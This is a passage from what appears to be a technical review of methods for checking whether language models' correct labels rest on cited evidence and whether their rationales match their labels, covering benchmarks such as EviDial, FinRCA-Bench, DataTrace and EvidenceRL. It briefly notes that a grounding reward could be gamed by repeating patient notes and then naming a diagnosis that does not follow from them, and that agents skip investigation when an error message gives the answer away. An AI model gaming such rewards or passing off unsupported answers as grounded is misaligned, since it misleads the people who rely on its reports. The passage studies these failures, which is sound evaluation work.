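which is 5 for five uncorrelated judges and 1 for five identical ones. The panel scored 1.40, so Xu and colleagues write that it carried roughly the information of 1.4 independent raters.

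A ratio of 1.4 can come from judges who share a bias or from judges who are nearly always right. As the paper's appendix explains, accurate judges' votes correlate because they all track the truth. Suppose five judges each get 5% of cases wrong, independently, and the two possible answers are equally common. Their votes correlate at 0.81, and the ratio is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.81²) = 1.38.

The results were much worse in the test with controlled changes. Xu and colleagues edited interviews so that the correct state was known, for example by deleting the evidence, adding a retraction or attributing a complaint to someone else. People recovered the intended state in 80–92% of cases, depending on the type of change, while individual language model judges did so in 4–28%. Technical errors caused some of the early failures, but the judges still failed after these were fixed. They came from the same model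 families as the judges used to produce the reference.

To check the benchmark's automated reference, two annotators independently labelled 120 pairs without seeing its answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The reference matched the human consensus in 76.5% of cases. Xu and colleagues then rescored the models' predictions on the overlapping pairs. The average unsupported share was 79.1% with the human labels and 81.8% with the automated ones, and it changed by at most 4.9 points for any combination of model and prompt. The reference is often wrong about individual pairs, but the overall share seems sound. However, the annotators applied the same four rules as the reference, so this check doesn't show that the rules set the right standard.

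### Missing, uncited and irrelevant evidence

EviDial deals with evidence that is missing from the input. A correct label can also lack support because the model cites the wrong thing, or too little. Suppose a model correctly labels the barbecue comment from the first section "keep":

- **Evidence absent from the input.** The system cut the comment off after the swear word. "Keep" is still right, but the visible words don't settle it.
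- **Evidence present but not cited.** The model reads the whole comment but quotes only the swear word, leaving out the barbecue that it describes.
- **Evidence cited but irrelevant.** The model quotes "from a new restaurant", which has no bearing on whether the comment attacks anyone.

The first problem calls for more input or an abstention, while the other two call for better citations. An evaluator has to compare the reference evidence with both the model's input and its citations to tell the three problems apart.

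*FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) made this comparison for accounting. A model is given synthetic company records and must work out why a payment doesn't reconcile with the other records, choosing one of 15 causes or "no failure". Ghawate planted each fault, so the evidence needed to establish it is known. A retrieval program followed recorded links, such as the one between an invoice and its payment, to find records for GPT-5.6-sol, which then returned a label and its evidence.

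The model got 318 of 439 labels right (72.4%). Ghawate could evaluate the evidence in 437 cases, and in 311 of them the label was right but the returned evidence was wrong or incomplete. By the measures defined for EviDial, the unsupported-correct rate is 0.712 (311/437) and the unsupported share is 0.978 (311/318).

In 254 of the 318 correct cases, the retrieval program hadn't supplied all the required evidence, so the model couldn't have cited all of it. The program had supplied it in the other 64, but only 7 correct labels came with satisfactory evidence, so in at least 57 cases the model received the evidence and failed to return it. The model never invented a record, and every identifier it cited was valid, so checking that citations exist would not have revealed the missing evidence. Its citations covered only 21.3% of the required identifiers.

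Ghawate gives three possible reasons why the 254 labels were right despite incomplete retrieval. Other records may have carried the same information, the requirements may have been stricter than the label needed, or the model may have recognised a partial pattern. The experiment can't show which of these apply. A conventional classifier trained on features of the records got 95.4% of labels right, so the records clearly contain strong patterns. Nobody checked whether the cited records supported the model's explanations, so the 0.978 measures only failure to meet Ghawate's requirements, and an accountant might find those requirements excessive.

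Annotators for ContractNLI marked the relevant passages in each contract, which makes it easier to tell missing evidence from irrelevant evidence. When Nayakanti and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen model for quotations, 83% of the passages it cited were marked as relevant, but it found only 35% of the marked passages. Irrelevant citations were much rarer than omissions. The low recall is partly a result of the scoring, since annotators marked about two passages per case and the model usually quoted one, which might be enough for a reader.

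Accuracy did not reliably indicate which model cited evidence well. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the four models that Nayakanti and colleagues tested without further training, with 80.8% of labels right, but its F1 score for evidence was only 0.493. The Qwen model had the same evidence score with 74.7% of labels right. Gemma-4-31B had the best evidence score, 0.625, with 78.6% of labels right.

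A model that gathers its own evidence can also fail to collect what it needs. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) tests medical models that request information over up to eight turns. The best model both reached a correct diagnosis and collected all the evidence physicians considered essential in only 30.9% of cases.

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) gives a database example in which a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because of an outdated exchange rate. Two agents name the exchange-rate table as the cause. One has inspected the tables on the path from it to the dashboard, while the other has covered only a third of that path and guessed.

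Kwok and colleagues count a correct answer as unsupported if the agent inspected less than half of the path. The unsupported share averaged 18% across seven proprietary models. This is far below the figures from EviDial and FinRCA-Bench, but the standard is far easier to meet because an agent needs to open only half of the evidence and doesn't have to cite it. The figures therefore can't be used to rank the tasks or the models.

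In DataTrace, all 75 unsupported correct answers came from cases where the system had reported an explicit failure, and in some of these cases the error message named the faulty column. In the 105 correct cases without a reported failure, the agents had always inspected enough to support their answer. This suggests that agents skip the investigation when the wording of the problem reveals the answer.

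### Training against lucky guesses

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, tried to train this behaviour away. Their models diagnose heart conditions from hospital records or answer bar exam questions, and write out their reasoning. A natural language inference model compares the reasoning with each section of the evidence and computes

g = P(entailment) − P(contradiction),

keeping the score furthest from zero. The categories then depend on g and on whether the answer is correct:

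| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| g above 0.5 | Evidence-based | Grounded error |
| g from −0.5 to 0.5 | Weakly supported | Unsupported error |
| g below −0.5 | Lucky guess | Hallucination |

A correct label counts as a lucky guess here only if the evidence contradicts the reasoning, so not every unsupported correct label is a lucky guess. Tamo and colleagues also use "faithfulness" for the share of correct answers that are based on evidence, although this share measures support.

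Training uses GRPO, with 1 point for valid formatting, up to 1 for correctness and up to 2 for grounding, where the grounding reward is 2 × (g + 1)/2. A well-formatted correct answer with g = −0.8 earns 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, while a well-formatted wrong answer with g = 0.8 earns 1 + 0 + 1.8 = 2.8. A well-grounded wrong answer can therefore earn more than a poorly grounded correct one. A correct answer with g = 0.8 earns 3.8.

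On the heart cases, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the share of predictions that were correct and evidence-based from 31.8% to 61.6%, and cut lucky guesses from 6.2% to 3.4%. Its F1 score for diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. On the bar exam, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's evidence-based answers rose from 18.8% to 41.0%, and its lucky guesses fell from 12.8% to 4.3%. Its accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, which is well within the margin of error.

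Most of the improvement in diagnosis didn't require the grounding reward. With rewards for correctness and format alone, the smaller model's F1 score was 57.5, slightly higher than with the full reward. Its average grounding score rose from 45.3 to 56.4, compared with 77.0 with the full reward. The grounding reward therefore improved agreement with the evidence but slightly reduced accuracy.

Some of that agreement may be specific to the model that scored it. When Tamo and colleagues used a different inference model as judge, the evidence-based share of correct answers still rose for all five trained models, but by only 1.0 to 15.5 points. The reward also tests whether the evidence entails the reasoning, so a model could score well by repeating the patient's notes and then naming a diagnosis that doesn't follow from them.

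Fine-tuning models to imitate good examples worked much worse than reinforcement learning. When Tamo and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on examples of diagnoses with reasoning, its average grounding score fell from 37.1 to 1.2. In Kwok and colleagues' study of database agents, fine-tuning on correct evidence paths raised the unsupported share from 16.3% to 52.1%, while reinforcement learning that rewarded inspecting the evidence lowered it to 5.4% and raised accuracy. Both results fit the idea that imitation teaches a model what a supported answer looks like without teaching it to find the support.

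However, training on labels alone doesn't always make evidence worse. Nayakanti and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on ContractNLI labels, with no rationales or quotations. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, and when they then asked for quotations, the F1 score for evidence rose from 0.493 to 0.564. Among cases with citations, the share where every quotation matched the contract word for word rose from 61.8% to 78.0%. Among cases where the contract was relevant, the share with any citation fell from 96.5% to 93.4%. This conflicts with their suggestion that the model cited evidence in more cases because it less often mistook a relevant contract for one that doesn't mention the statement. It isn't clear why learning labels improved the evidence, and they ran the training only once.

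## Wrong labels despite the right evidence

A model can find the passages that settle a question and still assign the wrong label. This mistake is easier for a reviewer to correct than missing the passages, because the quotation shows why the label is wrong. If the model quotes the wrong passages, the reviewer has to search the whole document.

Elbakian and Carton tried to measure how often each kind of mistake happens. They tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced, so the error rates they found are weak evidence about current systems. Their method is still worth understanding in detail, partly because one scoring problem probably changes what their main result means.

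### Precision, recall and F1 for evidence

Suppose annotators mark four sentences of a document as reference evidence. The model quotes five sentences, and three of them are among the four. Then

precision = 3/5 = 0.60 (the share of the quotation that is reference evidence)

recall = 3/4 = 0.75 (the share of the reference evidence that the model quoted)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67.

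A model can get perfect recall by quoting the whole document, but its precision will then be low. F1 lies between the two scores and never exceeds their average. Researchers can also compute these scores by counting words instead of sentences.

### Five datasets and seven prompts

Elbakian and Carton took 300 items from each of five datasets with human-marked evidence:

- **MultiRC:** is a proposed answer to a question about a short text true or false?
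- **SciFact:** does a research abstract support a claim, contradict it, or give no information about it?
- **WikiAttack:** does a comment by a Wikipedia editor attack someone?
- **Evidence Inference:** according to a scientific article, did one treatment increase an outcome compared with another, decrease it, or make no significant difference?
- **HealthFC:** does a medical review or trial support a health claim, refute it, or leave it open?

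They used seven prompts. The zero-shot prompt gave no worked examples, and the few-shot prompt gave two for each label. Two more prompts also asked for quotations, either after the label or before it. The last three supplied the human-marked evidence alongside the document, supplied it without the document, or deleted it from the document. GPT-4 got these percentages of labels right:

| Prompt | MultiRC | SciFact | WikiAttack | Evidence Inference | HealthFC |
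|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 88.7 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| Few-shot | 89.3 | 84.3 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Label, then quotations | 89.7 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| Quotations, then label | 86.1 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 88.8 | 78.3 |
| Evidence supplied with document | 88.7 | 94.7 | 81.3 | 90.7 | 94.7 |
| Evidence supplied alone | 82.7 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Evidence deleted | 66.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 72.1 | 67.7 |

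GPT-4 did better when it gave the label first, by a statistically significant 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. Elbakian and Carton nevertheless write in their introduction that the order doesn't matter.

They also report that asking for quotations made GPT-4 more accurate on Evidence Inference (88.8% against 80.9%). But with that prompt, GPT-4 produced no valid quotation for 121 of the 300 articles, and the 88.8% covers only the other 179. If the missing articles were harder than average, the improvement could come entirely from leaving them out. The error analysis below also excludes these articles.

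### Sorting the errors

The error analysis starts with the items that a model got wrong when it quoted evidence first. For each one, Elbakian and Carton checked whether the model's evidence recall had been low or high, and whether it gave the right label when they supplied the human-marked evidence. This produces four groups:

| | Right label with evidence supplied | Wrong label with evidence supplied |
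|---|---|---|
| Low recall | Missed evidence | Unexplained |
| High recall | Confounding evidence | Misinterpretation |

In one example from SciFact, GPT-4 missed the relevant evidence. The claim is that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells, and the abstract opens by saying that such cells "can display markedly different phenotypes". GPT-4 quoted nothing and answered that the abstract gave no information about the claim. When given only that opening sentence, it correctly answered that the abstract contradicts the claim.

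In the confounding group, the model had already quoted most of the reference evidence, so missing evidence can't explain the error. Elbakian and Carton infer that other passages misled it. In the misinterpretation group, the model had the evidence both times and drew the wrong conclusion both times. These are the numbers of errors in each group, with GPT-4 first and Gemini second:

| Dataset | Missed evidence | Unexplained | Confounding evidence | Misinterpretation |
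|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 5 / 6 | 10 / 11 | 9 / 5 | 17 / 15 |
| SciFact | 5 / 9 | 7 / 10 | 30 / 24 | 8 / 5 |
| WikiAttack | 0 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 26 / 40 | 46 / 39 |
| Evidence Inference | 5 / 15 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 6 | 5 / 11 |
| HealthFC | 40 / 24 | 4 / 19 | 7 / 6 | 4 / 5 |

GPT-4's most common type of error differs by dataset. Confounding evidence accounts for 30 of 50 errors on SciFact, misinterpretation for 46 of 77 on WikiAttack, and missed evidence for 40 of 55 on HealthFC. Elbakian and Carton consider the first two patterns encouraging because re-examining evidence the model has already found could correct such errors.

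The groups are less clear-cut than their names suggest. Both models ran at temperatures that make their answers vary (0.7 for GPT-4 and 1.0 for Gemini), so some errors would disappear if the same prompt ran again. Such an error would count as missed or confounding evidence even if the supplied passages had no effect. Running the original prompt twice would show how common this is, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

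Mistakes in the reference labels can also look like misinterpretation, because a model that interprets the evidence correctly is marked wrong whenever the label is wrong. For example, Elbakian and Carton had to relabel HealthFC after finding that its English labels didn't always match the original German verdicts.

The table also omits how often recall was high when the label was right. This can be calculated using the paper's later table on low-recall items, assuming both tables use the same recall threshold (the paper doesn't give it). On SciFact, GPT-4 mislabelled 12 of 67 low-recall items (18%) and 38 of 232 high-recall items (16%). Most SciFact errors had high recall because most SciFact items did. On HealthFC, it mislabelled 44 of 150 low-recall items (29%) but only 11 of 104 high-recall items (11%), so on that dataset it was more often right when it found the reference evidence.

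### When there is no evidence to find

Some items have no reference evidence. WikiAttack's annotators marked passages only in comments they considered attacks, and a SciFact abstract that gives no information about a claim has nothing to mark. If the model labels a harmless comment an attack and quotes part of it, recall is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A scoring program still has to assign a value, and a common choice is 1, on the grounds that the model missed nothing.

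Elbakian and Carton don't state their rule, but their averages suggest that they made this choice. For GPT-4's errors on WikiAttack, average recall was 0.92, average precision 0.18 and average F1 0.15. A single item with that precision and recall would have an F1 of 0.30, twice the reported average. The published averages would result if 80% of the errors were harmless comments labelled as attacks, each with recall 1, precision 0 and F1 0, and the other 20% had ordinary average scores (recall 0.60, precision 0.90 and F1 0.75). The SciFact averages (0.75, 0.12 and 0.11) fit the same explanation if about 60% of the errors had no reference evidence. Other shares would fit too, so these are only rough reconstructions.

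If this is right, most of the WikiAttack errors in the "misinterpretation" and "confounding" groups are there because of the scoring rule. The model saw an attack in a comment where the annotators saw none, so there was no human evidence for it to recover and then misread. That is still an error of interpretation in the everyday sense. But the quotation helps a reviewer much less than the group's name suggests, because it contains only the passage that misled the model.

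The same problem affects the test with supplied evidence. If the prompt supplies an empty list of evidence for a harmless comment, the empty list reveals the label. This would explain why GPT-4 got 91.7% of labels right on WikiAttack with the evidence alone but only 81.3% with both the evidence and the comment. It could also account for many of the 30 confounding errors on SciFact. The model may wrongly find support in an irrelevant abstract, then change its answer when the prompt implies that the abstract contains no evidence.

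Items without reference evidence also weaken the paper's main evidence that bad quotations signal bad labels, which is that GPT-4's evidence F1 was higher when its label was right. The gap was largest on WikiAttack (0.85 with right labels, 0.15 with wrong ones) and SciFact (0.76 and 0.11). It was 0.24 on Evidence Inference, 0.12 on MultiRC and 0.08 on HealthFC. On items without reference evidence, the gap is partly automatic. A model that correctly answers "no information" normally quotes nothing and gets full marks for evidence, but if it wrongly answers "supports", it has to quote something and gets zero.

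Gemini's F1 scores on Evidence Inference are also inconsistent with its precision and recall. When its label is correct, its quotations average 0.83 for F1, 0.63 for precision and 0.61 for recall. An item's F1 can't exceed the average of its precision and recall, so these three figures can't all cover the same items. Perhaps the F1 average leaves out items where the quotation and the reference don't overlap.

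MultiRC gives better evidence of misinterpretation because its annotators marked passages for both true and false answers. About 41% of both models' errors there are wrong labels despite the right evidence, and supplying the evidence did not raise GPT-4's accuracy above the few-shot level. Failure to find the passage was seldom the cause of GPT-4's errors.

### Why models missed evidence

Elbakian and Carton also asked whether models overlook evidence because they can't interpret it. They took every low-recall item, including those with correct labels, and compared the label the model gave with the evidence deleted and with the evidence supplied. (The deletion tests described later in this reference remove the passages that the model cites, whereas this one removes the passages that people marked.)

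Across the five datasets, GPT-4 had 369 low-recall items. In 28 of them (8%), it was wrong both with and without the evidence, as one would expect if it couldn't interpret the evidence. In 104 (28%), it was wrong without the evidence and right with it. In 223 (60%), it was right either way. Elbakian and Carton conclude that models mostly miss evidence when the document contains other evidence that would do just as well.

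The small first group is good evidence against the idea that models skip what they can't understand. The conclusion about redundant evidence is weaker. A model can be right without the marked passages because of base rates or background knowledge, and on a true-or-false task like MultiRC it will often be right by luck. If redundancy led models to miss evidence, the low-recall items should also be easier than average to label with the evidence deleted. They were hardly any easier:

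| Dataset | Right with evidence deleted, low-recall items | Right with evidence deleted, all items |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 64% | 66% |
| HealthFC | 69% | 68% |
| Evidence Inference | 76% | 72% |

On SciFact and WikiAttack, the low-recall items were harder than average, but those averages include items with nothing to delete. So, although many documents seemed to contain enough for the right label without the marked passages, there is little sign that this is why the model missed those passages.

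### Evidence overlap in newer models

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* tests whether the pattern holds in newer models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used 1,048 expert judgements that rated a clinical trial's risk of a particular bias as low, unclear or high. Each model read a numbered list of sentences from the trial report, chose those relevant to the judgement, and gave a label. The reference evidence is the text the experts quoted.

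The benchmark scores evidence by Jaccard similarity, the number of sentences in both the reference evidence and the model's quoted evidence divided by the number in either. In the earlier example, with four reference sentences, five quoted sentences and three in common, the score is 3/6 = 0.5.

Across ten models, evidence similarity averaged 0.59–0.69 when the label was right and 0.42–0.52 when it was wrong. Models therefore gave somewhat worse evidence with wrong labels, but often still gave much of the right evidence. Labels were wrong for 18.6–40.1% of predictions with similarity of at least 0.8, and right for 51–72% of those below 0.8. For Gemini 3 Flash, the association between strong evidence and a correct label wasn't statistically significant.

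Huang and colleagues call a correct label with similarity below 0.8 a "blind guess". The name is too harsh, because it can apply even when the model found everything the experts did. For example, if the experts quoted one sentence and the model cites that sentence plus another, similarity is 0.5.

Their example also raises doubts about the reference evidence. The question is whether missing outcome data biased a trial of doxycycline for a skin disease. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered "low" and cited two sentences, one saying that the researchers imputed missing data and the other describing which participants the analyses included. The reference evidence is a sentence about the decision to recruit 256 patients. The model's sentences are much more relevant to the question, but their similarity to the reference is zero.

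Supplying the reference evidence didn't help here. One model got 64.2% of labels right when it had the surrounding text and chose its own evidence, and 61.4% when it saw only the experts' evidence sentences. The difference is about 30 items in a single run, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the likely reason, as Huang and colleagues suggest, is that isolated sentences lose context needed for the judgement. GPT-4's accuracy on MultiRC and HealthFC also fell when it got the evidence without the document.

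A model can also cite the right passage without understanding it. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests whether models can tell a medical note containing an error from a correct version of the same note. Models often report an error in both. On one English test set, 15 models that failed in this way cited the sentence with the real error in 69% of flawed notes, against 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. On a Japanese test set, the figure was 42%. If a model gives the same verdict after the error is corrected, its accurate citation on the flawed note is weak evidence that it identified what was wrong with the sentence, because it may have chosen that sentence only because errors tend to occur there.

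Finer categories than low and high recall would separate some of these cases. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) distinguishes finding almost none of the evidence, finding an incomplete or cluttered set, failing to combine mostly correct evidence, and stating the wrong value or format despite evidence for the correct answer. But it sorts errors by overlap and correctness without querying the model again, so it can't show whether better evidence would have changed the answer.

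### Words that point to another label

Another approach uses no human annotation and instead identifies which words in the input are associated with each label. In *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 label texts and explain its labels. He also trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each word a positive or negative weight for each label. For each text, he took the five most influential words or word pairs and counted how many with positive weights (supporting) and how many with negative weights (contradicting) the explanation mentioned.

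| Dataset | Supporting, correct label | Supporting, wrong label | Contradicting, correct label | Contradicting, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia topics | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| News topics | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

Explanations of wrong labels mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting words than explanations of correct labels. The pattern held with a second type of simple classifier and with three or seven words per text. An earlier version of the paper also included a fourth dataset, on emotions, which the later version omits. In that dataset, explanations of wrong labels mentioned contradicting words about as often as explanations of correct ones (24.9% against 25.1%).

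The meaning of this finding depends on which label the words contradict, and Patil is inconsistent about that. In some places it is DeepSeek-R1's predicted label, in another the simple classifier's predicted label, and in the conclusion the true label. Suppose a story about a phone maker's falling sales belongs under "technology", but the model labels it "business" and mentions "sales" in its explanation. That word supports the model's label and contradicts the true one. If "contradicting" means against the model's own label, the study found that explanations of wrong labels tend to undermine those labels, so a reader could use them to catch mistakes. If it means against the true label, the study found only that explanations of wrong labels support wrong labels, as any rationale that fits its label would.

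Patil also deleted words from the news stories and had the model label the stories again. Accuracy was 85.4% after random deletions, 84.8% after deleting supporting words and 87.7% after deleting contradicting words. These words evidently affect the model's labels, at least a little. But the experiment doesn't test whether the model's explanations mention the words that affected its labels. Patil also acknowledges that the coverage scores measure agreement with an outside classifier, not faithfulness.

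### Right facts, wrong action

AI agents can also read a situation correctly and still choose the wrong action. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studies models that choose an agent's next action from a list without writing any text. Because these models give no rationale, the researchers separately asked them factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. For the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1 as a reasoning model for comparison, 73–85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

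This figure needs the same correction as the SciFact errors. One of the six, JEV, answered every question correctly in 83% of situations, but only 73% of its errors came from those situations, so it was less likely to choose wrongly when it had the facts right. The factual questions also didn't always cover everything the decision needed, and some actions marked wrong were as good as the reference ones.

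To rule out missing facts as an explanation, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations where the answers to the questions fully determine the correct action. JEV chose correctly in 79% of them when given the record of events and in all of them when given a list of eight facts, only four of which mattered to the decision. Adding JEV's own earlier answers to the record raised its accuracy to 97%. A program that applied the rules to those answers reached 99.6%, so the model had the right facts but failed to use them.

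The risk-of-bias benchmark contains a comparable test. It uses a newer version of the guidelines, in which fixed rules turn answers to factual questions into a risk level. When Llama 3.3 70B judged the risk of bias in outcome measurement directly, it was right 56.2% of the time. When Huang and colleagues applied the rules to its answers to the factual questions, the result was right 83.2% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two figures were almost the same, at 83.5% and 84.1%.

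## Testing whether the rationale points to the label

A rationale should at least match the label it accompanies. The most direct way to check this is to show a verifier only the rationale and ask which label it implies. If the answer differs from the model's label, the rationale and the label are inconsistent. The verifier can be a person, as in the study of persuasive images, or a language model.

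The test measures whether the rationale supports the label, but it can't check whether the rationale is true, because the verifier hasn't seen the input. For example, the false claim that the swear word in the barbecue comment is a personal attack would pass, because it supports removing the comment.

### Inconsistency rate and kappa

Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, use two scores for this comparison. The inconsistency rate is the share of outputs where the verifier's label differs from the model's. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

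κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of outputs where the two labels agree, or 1 minus the inconsistency rate. Chance agreement, p_e, is the share where they would agree if the verifier ignored the rationales but still gave each label as often as it does now.

The inconsistency rate can be misleadingly low when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a moderation model labels 90 of 100 comments "acceptable", and the verifier answers "acceptable" every time. The inconsistency rate is only 10%, even though the verifier has not identified any of the comments the model rejected. Chance agreement is also 0.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0), so kappa is 0. The verifier may be at fault, or the model may write the same approving rationale whatever its label.

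Kappa isn't enough alone either, because it changes with the balance of labels even when the number of mismatches stays the same:

| Model's labels | Verifier | Inconsistency rate | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 acceptable, 10 not | Always answers "acceptable" | 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 90 acceptable, 10 not | Disagrees on 5 of each label | 10% | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 50 acceptable, 50 not | Disagrees on 5 of each label | 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

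In each of the last two rows, 10 out of 100 people get a reason that doesn't fit their decision, although one kappa is nearly twice the other. A platform that wants to know how many users get mismatched reasons needs the inconsistency rate.

### Two models that nearly always pass

Yoon and colleagues' model reads a hospital discharge note and predicts whether the patient will die within 30 or 90 days. In another task, it judges whether a research abstract supports a clinical claim. Its classification head (a small network attached to the language model) computes a probability from the input, while the language model itself writes a rationale followed by a label. They trained both together because, when they trained on labels alone, the model wrote almost nothing but gibberish after the eleventh pass through the data.

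The verifier reads the rationale and must choose one of the two labels, going only by what the text implies:

| Task | Inconsistency rate | Kappa, rationale and written label | Kappa, written label and classification head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.03% | 0.987 | 0.607 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.18% | 0.975 | 0.606 |
| Clinical claims | 4.82% | 0.891 | 0.871 |

Kappa is essential for the 30-day task. Kappa and the inconsistency rate together imply that the written label was "death" for only about 1% of patients, so a verifier that always answered "alive" would have had an inconsistency rate of about 1%. The kappa of 0.987 rules out the possibility that the low inconsistency rate arose this way.

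The last column is less reassuring. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the explanations closely match the actual classification result, but the verifier compared the explanations with the label written in the text, whereas the probability comes from the classification head. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that on the 30-day task, the head and the text each predict about 80 deaths among 7,568 patients, but only about 50 of those predictions are for the same patients. The rationale and the written label disagree for about two patients. A doctor who acted on the head's prediction could therefore quite easily receive a rationale for the opposite outcome, especially when the prediction was death.

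The training data also makes agreement between the rationale and the written label likely. Another model generated up to five explanations with labels for each note, and the researchers kept the first one whose label was correct. Every training example therefore pairs a rationale with the label generated alongside it. On the development data for the 30-day task, this procedure produced no usable explanation for 138 of 302 deaths, compared with 101 of 7,203 survivals. If the training data lost deaths at a similar rate, it contained few explanations of deaths that were hard to predict from the notes.

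A rationale can also pass the test by stating its conclusion. If it ends by saying that the patient will probably survive, the verifier can get the label from that sentence alone. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, reduced this problem by deleting the concluding section and the prediction line before giving the rest to the verifier, GPT-5.5. Their models predict outcomes such as loan default from rows of a table, and learned from rationales written by a larger model that had been given the correct label.

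Liang and colleagues tested each of three models on 100 cases from each of four datasets. The verifier inferred the model's own label in 97–100% of cases, or 1,191 of 1,200 overall. Liang and colleagues don't report kappa, which matters mainly for the scores of 97–99%, because a few mismatches could include much of a rare class. Where agreement was perfect, kappa is 1 unless the model gave every case the same label.

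Removing the conclusion still leaves some strong hints about the label, because the training prompt required each rationale to state which way each feature pushes the prediction. One published rationale includes remarks that a certain document is more common among people who default, that this raises the risk, and that a low external score pushes the applicant toward higher risk. A verifier can add up these remarks to infer the label without understanding credit. But they are also the grounds for the label, so deleting them would leave nothing to test.

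On the loan dataset, all three models had perfect consistency, meaning their rationales always pointed to the label they gave. But the labels were often wrong, with F1 scores for predicting default of only 25.1–26.3 out of 100.

### Code reviewers that contradict themselves

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found many more mismatches. Five models judged whether programs met written requirements, with one correct and one buggy program for each task. With one prompt, the models gave a verdict and an explanation. With a longer one, they also had to fix any program they rejected. GPT-4o labelled each explanation as consistent with the verdict, contradictory or unclear.

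The study reports counts of contradictory and unclear explanations, not rates. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 141 such explanations with the shorter prompt and 97 with the longer one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 60 and 89, and GPT-4o gave 10 and 17. The published error rates imply slightly more than 1,000 verdicts per model on MBPP, so with the shorter prompt about 13% of Gemini's explanations were contradictory or unclear, compared with about 1% of GPT-4o's.

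The models' explanations also tended to contradict their decisions in different directions. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, it rejected a program but gave reasons it was correct. In 88% of Gemini's 147, it accepted a program but described defects in it. If these totals cover both prompts and all three benchmarks, nearly all of GPT-4o's bad explanations were contradictions, while more than half of Gemini's were unclear rather than contradictory.

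Both prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so a model that notices its mistake while explaining can't correct the verdict. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o rejected 73% of the correct HumanEval programs and 88% of the correct MBPP programs, so some of the explanations that contradicted its verdicts were probably more accurate than the verdicts. A reviewer can use such a contradiction to identify a verdict worth checking.

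The comparison between models is less certain. GPT-4o had the fewest failures, but it was both a reviewer and the judge of all the explanations. It may be more consistent, or it may find its own way of writing easier to follow. The judge could also see the verdict, which makes it easier to read a vague explanation as support. Yoon and colleagues' verifier avoided this problem because it wasn't shown the label, but it had to pick one even if the rationale was ambiguous, so some unclear rationales may have passed by chance. Hiding the label and allowing the answer "unclear" would combine the advantages of both designs.

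### Simulatability

Even a rationale that points to the right label may not help a reader predict it, because the input may already be enough. If a comment is an obvious threat, for example, anyone can predict that the model will remove it. Researchers therefore measure how much a rationale adds to simulatability, the extent to which an observer can predict a model's outputs. They compare how often the observer, called the simulator, predicts the model's label with the rationale and without it. Unlike the verifier, the simulator also reads the input.

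Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, applied this test to free-text rationales, which researchers had mostly scored by their similarity to human ones. Hase and colleagues objected, much as Jacovi and Goldberg did, that this scoring penalizes a rationale that fits a wrong prediction.

For each input x, the model gives a label ŷ and a rationale ê. Write 1[ŷ | x, ê] for a score that is 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ from the input and the rationale, and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of one rationale is then

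1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x],

which is 1 if the rationale corrects the simulator, −1 if it misleads the simulator, and 0 if it makes no difference. In one commonsense question, the task is to say when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The human explanation in the dataset is "being able to use", which is the wording of a different option. It misled the simulator and scored −1.

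Label leakage is a problem for this measure. "This comment should be removed" tells the simulator exactly what the model did without giving any reason for it. Hase and colleagues therefore divide the rationales into two groups according to whether the simulator can predict the label from the rationale alone. They average the effect within each group and then average the two results:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

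LAS₁ is the average effect among the leaking rationales and LAS₀ is the average among the others.

Suppose a moderation model labels 100 comments. For 90 of them, its rationale only restates the label, and for the other 10 it describes the comment without giving the label away. From the comments alone, the simulator predicts 54 of the 90 labels and 6 of the 10. With the rationales, it predicts all 90, but only 5 of the 10. Then

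LAS₁ = (90 − 54) / 90 = 0.40

LAS₀ = (5 − 6) / 10 = −0.10

LAS = ½ (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.15.

Without the adjustment, the gain would be (95 − 60) / 100 = 0.35. The adjustment lowers the score by more than half, but the remaining score still comes from rationales that give no reasons. The adjustment limits how much the leaking group can contribute to the score, but it doesn't check whether any rationale in that group contains more than the label.

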